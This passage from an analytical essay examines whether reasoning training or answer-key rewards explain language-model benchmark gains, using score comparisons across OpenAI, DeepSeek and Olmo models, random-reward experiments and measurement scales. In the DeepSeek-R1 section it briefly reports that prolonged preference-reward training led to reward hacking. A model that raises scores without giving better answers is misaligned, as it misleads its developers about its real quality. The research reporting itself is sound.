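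However, models store many of the facts they fail to produce, and two studies from 2026 found that reasoning helps retrieve them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. In models built for reasoning, turning it on recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, compared with 5–20% of those that weren't stored.

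*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examined why reasoning helps models recall facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 20.6% of the questions in a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA with reasoning off and 27.9% with it on. Replacing the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length gave a score of 26.2%, so filler produced about three quarters of the gain. A single copy of the phrase helped less, which suggests that the model used the extra tokens for computation.

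The content of the reasoning also mattered. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered incorrectly without reasoning but correctly after listing the kings in order. Giving the model such related facts with reasoning switched off also improved its answers, even after the researchers had removed statements that gave the answer away. Neither mechanism involves deducing the answer step by step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that complex questions benefited more than simple ones.

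These studies complicate the idea that a chain of thought helps only where a problem has explicit steps. They give little support to the idea that answer keys explain o1's gains, because switching reasoning on and off in one model measures the effect of test-time compute, whereas the verifier's law is about training. The effect on recall is also usually smaller than in mathematics. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 14.9 points on TriviaQA and 55.0 points on MATH. The gains were nearly equal for Olmo 3 7B Think, another open-weight reasoning model, at 13.7 points on TriviaQA and 14.2 on MATH.

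### Health advice

HealthBench, also from OpenAI, tests models on realistic conversations about health. Physicians wrote a rubric that lists the criteria for a good response, such as accuracy, safety and communication. There is no single right answer, but good advice often requires a model to combine symptoms, consider several explanations and decide how urgent the problem is.

According to OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench, o1 41.8% and o3 59.8%. On a subset of harder conversations, they scored 0.0%, 7.9% and 31.6%. Health advice therefore improved a lot without an answer key. The next table compares these gains with those on SimpleQA and includes two GPT-5 models, the chat model gpt-5-main and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. The SimpleQA scores in the first row come from *simple-evals* and the others from the GPT-5 system card, where GPT-4o's score is about 4 points higher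 than in *simple-evals*.

| Model pair | SimpleQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 40.1 to 42.6 (+2.5) | 32.0 to 41.8 (+9.8) |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 44 to 54 (+10) | 32.0 to 59.8 (+27.8) |
| gpt-5-main to gpt-5-thinking | 46 to 55 (+9) | 54.3 to 67.2 (+12.9) |
| GPT-4o to gpt-5-main (both chat models) | 44 to 46 (+2) | 32.0 to 54.3 (+22.3) |

In every row, health advice gained more than factual recall. For the three pairs that end in a reasoning model, this is what one would expect if explicit steps mattered more than answer keys. But the final row shows almost the same contrast between two chat models. A triple difference, with GPT-4o and gpt-5-main as the second pair, gives

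> (27.8 − 10) − (22.3 − 2) = 17.8 − 20.3 = −2.5 points

On this calculation, reasoning training improved health advice no more than recall. This result is inconclusive because gpt-5-main came out after o3, and OpenAI may have used reasoning models to help train it. The two GPT-5 models were released closer together, and between them health advice gained only 3.9 points more than recall.

Health may also have been a rewarded domain. OpenAI reports improving GPT-5 for writing, coding and health. Health advice lacks an answer key, but training could still have rewarded it, because a second model can grade responses against a rubric. The same uncertainty applies to writing, the usual comparison domain, at least for GPT-5.

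The rubrics can favor longer responses, which have more chances to satisfy the criteria. OpenAI therefore began adjusting HealthBench scores for length in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. At that rate, o3's responses would have to be about 4,600 characters longer than GPT-4o's for length to explain the whole 27.8-point gain. That seems unlikely because OpenAI's recent Instant models average around 2,000 characters in total, but length could explain part of the gain.

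By 2026, long reasoning no longer seemed necessary for a high score on health evaluations. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI runs at low reasoning effort, performs nearly as well as the company's latest frontier models on a set of these evaluations. Much of the gain in health advice between GPT-4o and o3 may therefore have come from better training on health rather than from reasoning.

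### Physics, chemistry and biology

All GPQA Diamond questions are multiple choice, so every subject is scored the same way, yet OpenAI's results differ greatly by subject. OpenAI did not report the number of questions in each subject, but its subject and overall scores are consistent with 86 in physics, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology.

| Subject | Questions (inferred) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Change, GPT-4o to o1 |
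|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 | +33.3 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 | +24.5 |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 | +7.6 |

The estimate is 33.3 − 7.6 = 25.7 points when physics is the treated domain and biology is the comparison. Ease of scoring can't explain this gap, since a program marks biology and physics answers the same way. Starting points can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's scores in the two subjects were only 2.1 points apart.

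The weak point is that there were only 19 biology questions, so a gain of 7.6 points equals about one and a half more correct answers. When OpenAI instead chose each answer by a vote among 64 attempts, GPT-4o got 12 biology questions right, o1-preview got 14, and o1, the stronger model, got 13.

If we assume that the change in accuracy varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error of the average gain is roughly 9 points in biology (40/√19) and 4 points in physics (40/√86). The 25.7-point gap between the physics and biology gains would then be about two and a half standard errors, which is suggestive. The 16.9-point gap between chemistry and biology would be less than two standard errors and could easily be chance. Epoch AI also failed to reproduce the overall rise for o1-preview, which is another reason for caution.

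If the gap is real, it may be because physics questions more often require a series of calculations, while biology questions depend more on knowing the right fact. That would match the small gains on SimpleQA. But the gap could also fit the verifier's law, which is about training rewards, because physics may have supplied more of them. Physics textbooks are full of problems with numerical answers, which are easy to turn into rewards, and the second-hand account of OpenAI's training in *ChatGPT o1* mentions physics alongside mathematics and coding but leaves out biology.

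OpenAI could settle this most directly by publishing how many problems it rewarded in each subject. Without that, outside researchers could sort a larger set of science questions by the number of steps each requires. If biology questions with many steps gained as much as physics questions with many steps, and one-step questions gained little in either subject, the number of steps would be the better explanation. If physics still gained more at every number of steps, that would favour the supply of training problems as the explanation, although GPT-4o may also have known more physics to begin with.

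Researchers could test whether biology lagged because it had fewer rewarded problems by training one copy of a model on checkable physics problems and another on the same number of checkable biology problems, matched for difficulty and number of steps. They would then test each copy on new questions in its own subject. Equal gains would support this explanation. If biology still gained less, its shortage of rewarded problems could not be the whole explanation.

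## Which two models to compare

The argument's second premise is that, apart from reasoning training, nothing that affects the scores changed between the "before" and "after" models. AI companies have little reason to release two models that differ only in reasoning training, so this premise nearly always fails to some extent. It fails most for commercial products whose training methods are private, and least for successive versions of one model whose developer has described each stage of training.

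### Commercial successors

People who compare GPT-4o with o1 usually assume that OpenAI built both from the same base model. If it didn't, the comparison counts any improvement in pretraining as an effect of reasoning training. The right "before" model is even less clear for o3, which may have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The table uses OpenAI's published scores to show how much this choice matters, with o3 as the "after" model, MATH as the rewarded test and SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, as the comparison.

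| "Before" model | Gain on MATH | Gain on SimpleQA | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 21.9 | 9.3 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.7 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.7 | −13.1 | 23.8 |

The highest estimate is three times the lowest, even though o3's scores are the same in every row. GPT-4.5 is easy to rule out because it is probably a much larger model. Choosing between the other two requires knowing which base model OpenAI used. An error of about 5 points matters when the estimate is 7.9 or 12.6, but it would hardly affect the 65-point gain on AIME between GPT-4o and o1.

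### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published much more about its models. It trained both V3, a chat model, and R1, a reasoning model, from the same base model, V3-Base, so pretraining doesn't explain the differences between them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the two models on the tests below. The last two tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, use a language model to judge responses to open-ended requests against those of a reference model. AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for response length, and ArenaHard uses more complex prompts, including some about code.

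| Test | V3 | R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | +40.6 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 97.3 | +7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 | +29.7 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | +5.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0 | 87.6 | +17.6 |
| ArenaHard | 85.5 | 92.3 | +6.8 |

The estimate is 40.6 − 17.6 = 23.0 points with AIME as the rewarded test and AlpacaEval as the comparison. But V3 had itself learned from an earlier version of R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained an expert model for each of several domains, such as mathematics or code, on a mixture of ordinary solutions and R1's longer ones, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned V3 on the experts' best answers. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, it used human-checked answers from an older chat model, V2.5.

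R1's outputs therefore raised V3's scores in mathematics and code but did not directly affect its writing, so the estimate of 23.0 is too low. DeepSeek measured this effect on V2.5, where training on the experts' answers raised MATH-500 from 74.6 to 83.2 and LiveCodeBench from 31.1 to 37.4. If V3 gained the same 8.6 points on MATH-500, R1's lead over a V3 without this data would have been 15.7 points instead of 7.1. The lead would probably have been smaller than 15.7, because V3 was a stronger model with less room to improve.

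V3 would not be an untreated model even without R1's outputs in its training, because DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning on it, with automatic checks for some mathematics and programming problems and a reward model for creative writing. The two models also differ in test-time compute, since DeepSeek capped V3's answers at 8,192 tokens and R1's at 32,768.

### Chat models trained on reasoning models' outputs

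V3 is probably not the only such case. Once a program confirms a reasoning model's answer, the working behind that answer is a useful training example for any model. Epoch AI infers that xAI trained the non-reasoning version of Grok-3 on such examples, because it scored so well on AIME 2025. This is only an inference, but companies rarely disclose this kind of data. A comparison that uses a chat model trained this way as the "before" model will understate the effect of reasoning training.

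The understatement could be very large. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. Another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples prepared for R1, with no reinforcement learning. A chat model that had imitated enough reasoning could in principle match or beat a model that received the reasoning training directly, and the estimated effect would then be zero or negative.

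Even base models may no longer be untreated. DeepSeek reports that it did not deliberately add synthetic data to V3-Base, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To check that its method did not depend on leaked reasoning, DeepSeek repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, the month before o1. The reasoning version scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, against 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Reasoning training therefore helped a model that could not have been trained on o1's outputs, though by about 14 points, compared with 40 or more in larger models.

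### One model with thinking switched on and off

Some models let the user turn long reasoning on or off. Both modes use the same parameters, so they don't differ in data, size or training. But as with the tests of factual recall, comparing them measures the effect of test-time compute, not of training. The comparison leaves out any benefit of reasoning training that also appears when long reasoning is off.

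The difference between a model's answers with and without reasoning can also overstate what reasoning adds. If a developer trained the model mostly to reason before answering, its answers without reasoning may be worse than those of an ordinary chat model.

Subtracting the on–off difference from the total gain doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the value of extra computation depends on the training. DeepSeek tested R1 and GPT-4o on problems from mathematics contests held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking a vote among 16 of GPT-4o's answers used more tokens in total than R1 did, yet barely improved GPT-4o's score. Those answers were independent and couldn't build on each other, while R1 could go back and correct a mistake within a single answer. Part of the gain therefore comes from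 training and computation together, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

### The stages of DeepSeek-R1

Successive versions of one model make better pairs if the developer documents what it changed between them. DeepSeek reports scores for three intermediate versions of R1, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, and for R1-Zero, which it trained separately by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

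| Version | Starting point | What DeepSeek trained it on |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards for correct answers and format |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable chains of thought, many of them rewritten from R1-Zero's |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks with automatic checks, plus a reward for keeping to one language |
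| Dev3 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, such as writing and translation |
| R1 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and general requests, with automatic rewards and reward models |

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, points out that the large fine-tuning stage started afresh from V3-Base. Dev2 supplied reasoning examples for Dev3 but not its parameters. So despite the order of the names, DeepSeek continued training the same model only from Dev1 to Dev2 and from Dev3 to R1.

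| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| **Code** | | | | | |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
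| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| **Open-ended requests** | | | | | |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Between Dev1 and Dev2, DeepSeek rewarded only tasks that a program could check. AIME rose by 15.0 points and LiveCodeBench by 6.0, while AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 and ArenaHard fell by 3.8. DeepSeek concludes that this kind of training does a lot for reasoning and little for tests of user preference. The estimate depends heavily on the tests, though:

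> AIME against AlpacaEval: 15.0 − 5.7 = 9.3 points
>
> AIME against ArenaHard: 15.0 − (−3.8) = 18.8 points
>
> MATH-500 against AlpacaEval: 1.7 − 5.7 = −4.0 points

The last estimate is negative because Dev1 already scored 94.2% on MATH-500. The SimpleQA score also rose in this stage, from 17.8% to 28.2%. That gain is larger than LiveCodeBench's and fits poorly with the small gains in factual recall that OpenAI reported for o1. Dev1's 17.8% was below V3-Base's 20.1%, so some of the gain may be recovery from damage done by the fine-tuning.

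Dev1 is also a partly treated "before" model. Its few thousand training examples came largely from R1-Zero, and it scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 15.6% for the base model at the start of R1-Zero's training. The step from Dev1 to Dev2 therefore measures what a second round of reasoning training added.

R1-Zero's own training is a better test of the first round, since it began from the base model and used nothing but automatic rewards. AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the MMLU score went from 87.1% for V3-Base to 88.8% for R1-Zero. The estimate is

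> (77.9 − 15.6) − (88.8 − 87.1) = 62.3 − 1.7 = 60.6 points

This is almost the same as the 62.3-point difference between GPT-4o and o1. The match is partly luck, but it makes it harder to argue that new data or a new base model produced most of o1's advantage on AIME. MMLU remains a poor comparison, particularly because DeepSeek's reasoning data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, about 31% of them on biology and 16% on physics. Biology therefore did not lack rewarded problems, at least at DeepSeek.

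In the final stage, from Dev3 to R1, the result reverses. AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7, or 41% and 22% of their earlier values. The paper reports these gains as 25% and 17%, but they are percentage points. AIME rose by only 1.7 points. With AIME still as the "rewarded" test and AlpacaEval as the comparison, the estimate is 1.7 − 25.5 = −23.8 points. DeepSeek was now rewarding both kinds of task, and mathematics had already gained most of what reinforcement learning could offer.

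So answers to open-ended requests could improve a great deal through reinforcement learning once DeepSeek rewarded good ones. It is less certain how much of this gain reflects better writing. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on V3's judgements, collected with ArenaHard's prompt format, so training rewarded R1 for satisfying a judge much like the one in the test. DeepSeek also used the reward models only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, and it gives no scores from just before then.

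Those 400 steps are evidence for verifiable rewards. DeepSeek found that longer training against the preference reward could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns higher scores without giving better answers. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps against automatic checks. Even if each training step helps chat as much as mathematics, a developer may be able to run many more useful steps in mathematics.

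### Olmo 3

DeepSeek described its training stages but did not release the data it used. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Outsiders can therefore check what training rewarded and compare versions from any two points in the process.

All the variants start from Olmo 3 Base, which has 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Think learns to write out long reasoning, first by imitating examples, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Instruct goes through the same three kinds of training but answers directly. Instruct was also trained with verifiable rewards, so it is not an untreated "before" model for Think. Comparing the two instead shows what long reasoning adds when both models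 have had such rewards, although their training examples also differ.

Olmo 3 RL-Zero comes closest to the experiment needed for the difference-in-differences argument. Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model in separate runs for mathematics, code, precise instruction-following and a general mixture. They also removed training problems that overlapped with the earlier data. The mathematics and code runs started from the same model, so the code run shows how mathematics scores change when training rewards something else. Subtracting that change from the mathematics run's gain in mathematics scores gives the extra benefit of rewarding mathematics.

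The published results compare Olmo 3.1 Think, the main 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with the older chat model Olmo 2 Instruct. They also include the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and the Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's data, both with 32 billion parameters.

| Test | Olmo 2 Instruct | Olmo 3.1 Think | Change | Qwen2.5 | Qwen trained on R1's data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
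| AIME 2024 | 4.6 | 80.6 | +76.0 | 15.7 | 70.3 | +54.6 |
| MATH | 49.2 | 96.2 | +47.0 | 80.2 | 92.6 | +12.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.6 | 83.3 | +72.7 | 49.9 | 79.5 | +29.6 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.4 | 68.1 | +31.7 | 36.7 | 23.8 | −12.9 |
| MMLU | 77.1 | 86.4 | +9.3 | 84.6 | 88.0 | +3.4 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 37.2 | 30.9 | −6.3 | 28.0 | 26.7 | −1.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 38.0 | 69.1 | +31.1 | 81.9 | 26.2 | −55.7 |

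Mathematics and code gained most in both pairs, and factual recall fell slightly in both, even though its answers can be checked against a key. The pairs differed on chat. The Olmo team rewarded general chat and instruction-following as well as mathematics and code, and the newer model improved on all four. About three quarters of the examples DeepSeek used to train the Qwen model were on mathematics or code, and that model scored far lower on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, than its ordinary counterpart.

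With AIME against AlpacaEval, the estimates are 44.9 points for Olmo and 110.3 for Qwen. An effect of 110 points is impossible on a test marked out of 100, and half of that figure comes from a decline in Qwen's chat score. The decline may be partly due to how the Olmo team ran AlpacaEval, since DeepSeek's V3 report gives only 49.1 for an even larger Qwen2.5 model. A comparison should not subtract one laboratory's AlpacaEval scores from another's.

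The open documentation shows another problem with the Olmo pair. Olmo 3 has a different base model from Olmo 2, and its developers deliberately included reasoning examples before post-training began. The gains in the table include the effect of those examples.

### Mid-training and random rewards

Those examples belong to mid-training, a late stage of pretraining in which developers switch from a broad mixture of text to a smaller selection, often heavy in mathematics and code. Olmo 3's mid-training covered 100 billion tokens, compared with up to 5.9 trillion in the main stage. Mid-training raises scores by itself and also changes how much a model gains from later reinforcement learning.

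The most surprising evidence for this comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were right. The table shows the gain on MATH-500 in percentage points.

| What earned the reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 attempts | 27.1 |
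| One particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards work like a placebo here, since they involve the same problems and algorithm without the information from an answer key. They produced about three quarters of the full gain, so the answer key accounts for fewer than 8 of the 29.1 points on this model and test. A difference-in-differences estimate would attribute all 29.1 points to verifiable rewards.

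Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's existing habit of reasoning by writing Python code, which it could not run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they did not. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more, even with random rewards. Random and incorrect rewards nearly always failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which had other habits, and sometimes made them worse.

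A later version of Shao and colleagues' paper suggests how random rewards could strengthen a habit. The algorithm, GRPO, limits how far one update can move the probability of each token:

> the update stops raising a probability at (1 + ε) × its old value, and stops lowering it at (1 − ε) × its old value

Suppose ε is 0.2. A token with probability 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, and a lower limit of 0.72. Random rewards push its probability up and down equally often, but only the downward pushes can reach a limit, so on average a common token becomes more common. A rare token with probability 0.01 can reach both its limits, 0.012 and 0.008, so it has no such upward bias.

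#### Had the model seen the test?

A simpler explanation, from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that only correct rewards gave steady gains on freshly generated arithmetic problems.

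Shao and colleagues' own results partly fit this. On AIME 2024, training with random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points, and rewarding correct answers raised them by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers was clearly better, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Three later papers make contamination less satisfying as a full explanation:

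- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training problems were clean because none of the datasets appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weak evidence, as a published list may be incomplete and problems circulate on many websites. The paper also reports gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family, and considers the effect of GRPO's limits too small to explain them. Its alternative is that stronger models make fewer mistakes for a random reward to reinforce.
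- *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards did help a Llama model, but only on two sets of logic tasks. That model used no code on them, so the habit Shao and colleagues found in Qwen can't be the explanation there.
- Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used synthetic arithmetic problems, which makes memorised answers an unlikely cause, and tested versions of OLMo 2 from many points in its training.

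Mao and colleagues ran the most useful experiment for choosing a model pair, because it shows what happens as mid-training begins. They trained each version for 500 steps with reinforcement learning, once with correct rewards and once with random ones.

| Version of OLMo 2 7B | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
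| End of pretraining (3.9 trillion tokens) | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | not given as a mean | 26.8 |

The early version learned almost nothing even when rewarded for correct answers. In the version from the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% to about 82%, while random rewards did little. Random rewards had a large average effect only after mid-training began, and even then four of the eight runs produced most of it. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

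They also trained the last version from pretraining and the first from mid-training on the same two sets of responses, with the same random rewards. The mid-training version gained 4.5 points with one set and 13.7 with the other, while the pretraining version gained 0.6 and 2.9. The quality of the responses can't explain this difference, so it must come from the models themselves.

*Checking the Checkers* leaves the cause open because the studies used different models, prompts and limits on the updates. The starting scores are also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training. Some of the reported gain may come from learning the expected answer format. Shao and colleagues found that even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes raise Qwen2.5-Math's initial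 score considerably.

#### Consequences for the comparison

Mid-training can distort a difference-in-differences estimate if it differs between the "before" and "after" models. Its direct effect on mathematics then enters the estimate, as in the invented example where new data adds 10 points to mathematics. Mid-training may have changed with o1 and certainly changed between Olmo 2 and Olmo 3. Comparing two models built on the same base model removes this problem.

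The other distortion remains even when both models share a base. If developers have prepared that base for mathematics but not for letter-writing, reinforcement learning may help mathematics more because of that preparation, not because mathematics has answer keys. Matching the domains on their starting scores would not solve this. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic, yet the best runs with correct rewards raised one to 8.5% and the other to 55%.

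Random rewards could help separate the two explanations. A developer could train copies of one model in each domain, some with real rewards and some with random ones, and subtract the random-reward gain before comparing domains. The remaining gain would be closer to what the reward's information contributes. For the end-of-pretraining version of OLMo 2, that contribution was about 75 points on arithmetic, so the Qwen results do not mean that correct rewards are generally unnecessary.

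### Fewer clean pairs

Hybrid models, which can answer immediately or reason at length first, make these comparisons harder. When OpenAI released o1, GPT-4o was still available as a separate chat model. A company that builds both modes into one model no longer needs to release a matching chat model, and a hybrid with its reasoning switched off is not equivalent to one. By 2026, even OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant used some low-effort reasoning.

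The previous year's hybrid is no better as a "before" model, because it has had reasoning training too, so comparing it with its successor shows only the effect of more of it. This could still be informative if the company said how much training it had added in each domain. The Olmo team made one such comparison possible by continuing the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 Think to produce Olmo 3.1 Think.

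To get a "before" model with no reasoning training at all, researchers may have to start from a version from before mid-training and train both models themselves. This is feasible with Olmo 3. Mid-training the 32-billion-parameter model took about a day and a half on 1,024 processors, or roughly $74,000 at the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. A laboratory could repeat that stage without the reasoning examples, then give one copy of the model ordinary chat training and another reasoning training.

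## How to put gains in different domains on one scale

The argument's fifth premise is that a one-point gain means the same amount of improvement in both domains. This is doubtful when one domain is scored by an exam and the other by people voting on which of two letters is better. The premise can fail even for two exams in the same subject, because which exam shows the larger gain can depend on the unit used.

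### Units for a gain

Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 60% to 80%. There are at least four ways to describe the improvement:

- In **percentage points**, the gain is 80 − 60 = 20.
- The **relative change** divides the gain by the old score, which gives 20/60, or 33%.
- The **share of errors removed** divides the gain by the old error rate, which gives 20/40, or 50%.
- The change in **log-odds** compares right answers with wrong ones. The odds of a right answer rise from 60:40 to 80:20, or from 1.5 to 4, and the natural logarithm of the odds rises by about 1.0.

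Two other units, win rates and Elo rating points, describe contests between models. Rating points express a win rate in logarithmic form:

> rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / (1 − win rate))

A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. The next table converts OpenAI's scores for GPT-4o and o1 into the four units for exams.

| Test | Percentage points | Relative change | Errors removed | Change in log-odds |
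|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +65.1 | +700% | 72% | +3.3 |
| MATH | +34.5 | +57% | 87% | +2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | +26.7 | +53% | 54% | +1.2 |
| MMLU | +2.8 | +3% | 23% | +0.3 |

AIME gained almost twice as many points as MATH, but o1 removed a larger share of the errors on MATH, where wrong answers fell from 39.7% to 5.2%. Both rankings are valid, and MMLU comes last in every column. The point gain is more useful to someone who wants a model to solve problems that GPT-4o could not, while the share of errors removed matters more to someone who has to check every answer.

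Log-odds are symmetric around 50%, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts the same as one from 80% to 90%. But not all gains in log-odds are comparable. o1's gain of 865 rating points on Codeforces implies that it would beat GPT-4o about 99% of the time, which is 5.0 in log-odds. This can't be compared with the gain of 3.3 on AIME, because it describes the odds of beating another competitor, not of solving a problem.

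### Floors and ceilings

All of these units assume that scores can range from 0 to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, such as GPQA or MMLU, a model that guesses scores about 25%. GPQA's usable range is therefore about 75 points, and o1's gain of 26.7 points covers 36% of it. That is slightly more than on MATH, where guessing is nearly useless and o1 gained 34.5% of the range.

Mistakes in the answer key lower the score a perfectly informed model would get. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 5,700 MMLU questions and found wrong keys, questions with two right answers and questions with none. The paper estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. If a perfectly informed model lost all of those questions, it would score 93.5%. With that ceiling, GPT-4o had only 5.5 points left to gain, and o1 gained 2.8 of them, or 51%.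 If OpenAI's table did swap the MMLU scores of o1 and o1-preview, the share rises to 78%, which is more than on AIME.

That is an extreme case, because a model can match a faulty answer key by luck or by having memorised it. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that models did as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. The real ceiling is probably between 93.5% and 100%. MMLU clearly ranks last when gains are measured in percentage points, but its last place is much less certain when they are measured as the share of errors removed.

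Hard tests can also contain errors that go unnoticed for years. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted them.

### Trends that are parallel on only one scale

The choice of unit also changes what parallel trends means. Using MMLU as the comparison means assuming that, without reasoning training, AIME and MMLU scores would have changed by the same amount. The AIME score that a successor to GPT-4o would have reached without that training therefore depends on the unit in which the changes are assumed to be equal.

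| What AIME would have shared with MMLU | AIME without reasoning training | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| The same gain in points | 12.1 | 62.3 |
| The same relative change | 9.6 | 64.8 |
| The same change in log-odds | 12.1 | 62.3 |
| The same share of errors removed | 30.5 | 43.9 |

Points and log-odds agree here only because GPT-4o's AIME score was about as far above 0 as its MMLU score was below 100. The estimate in the last row is almost 20 points lower, even though the data are the same.

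Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that parallel trends holds on every scale only if it holds for the whole distribution of untreated outcomes, not just for the average. That requires one of three situations. Treatment may be as good as random, so that both groups have the same distribution of these outcomes in each period. The distribution may be stable over time in both groups. Or the population may be a mixture of one part that is effectively randomised and another whose outcomes are stable.

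For two domains with one score each, the condition requires that, without treatment, either both scores start equal and end equal, or neither changes. GPT-4o's scores on AIME and MMLU were 78.7 points apart, so only the second is possible. Pairs like V3-Base and R1-Zero meet the condition automatically. Anyone comparing commercial successors has to defend a particular scale.

Roth and Sant'Anna also suggest checking whether the assumption implies something impossible. In US data on state minimum-wage rises between 2007 and 2015, it implied a negative number of workers earning roughly $5 to $7 an hour. The assumption can fail a similar check when applied to language models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5, a chat model without reasoning training, scored 36.7% on AIME, 27.4 points above GPT-4o. If GPT-4.5 had gained as many points over GPT-4o on MMLU, it would have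 scored 115%.

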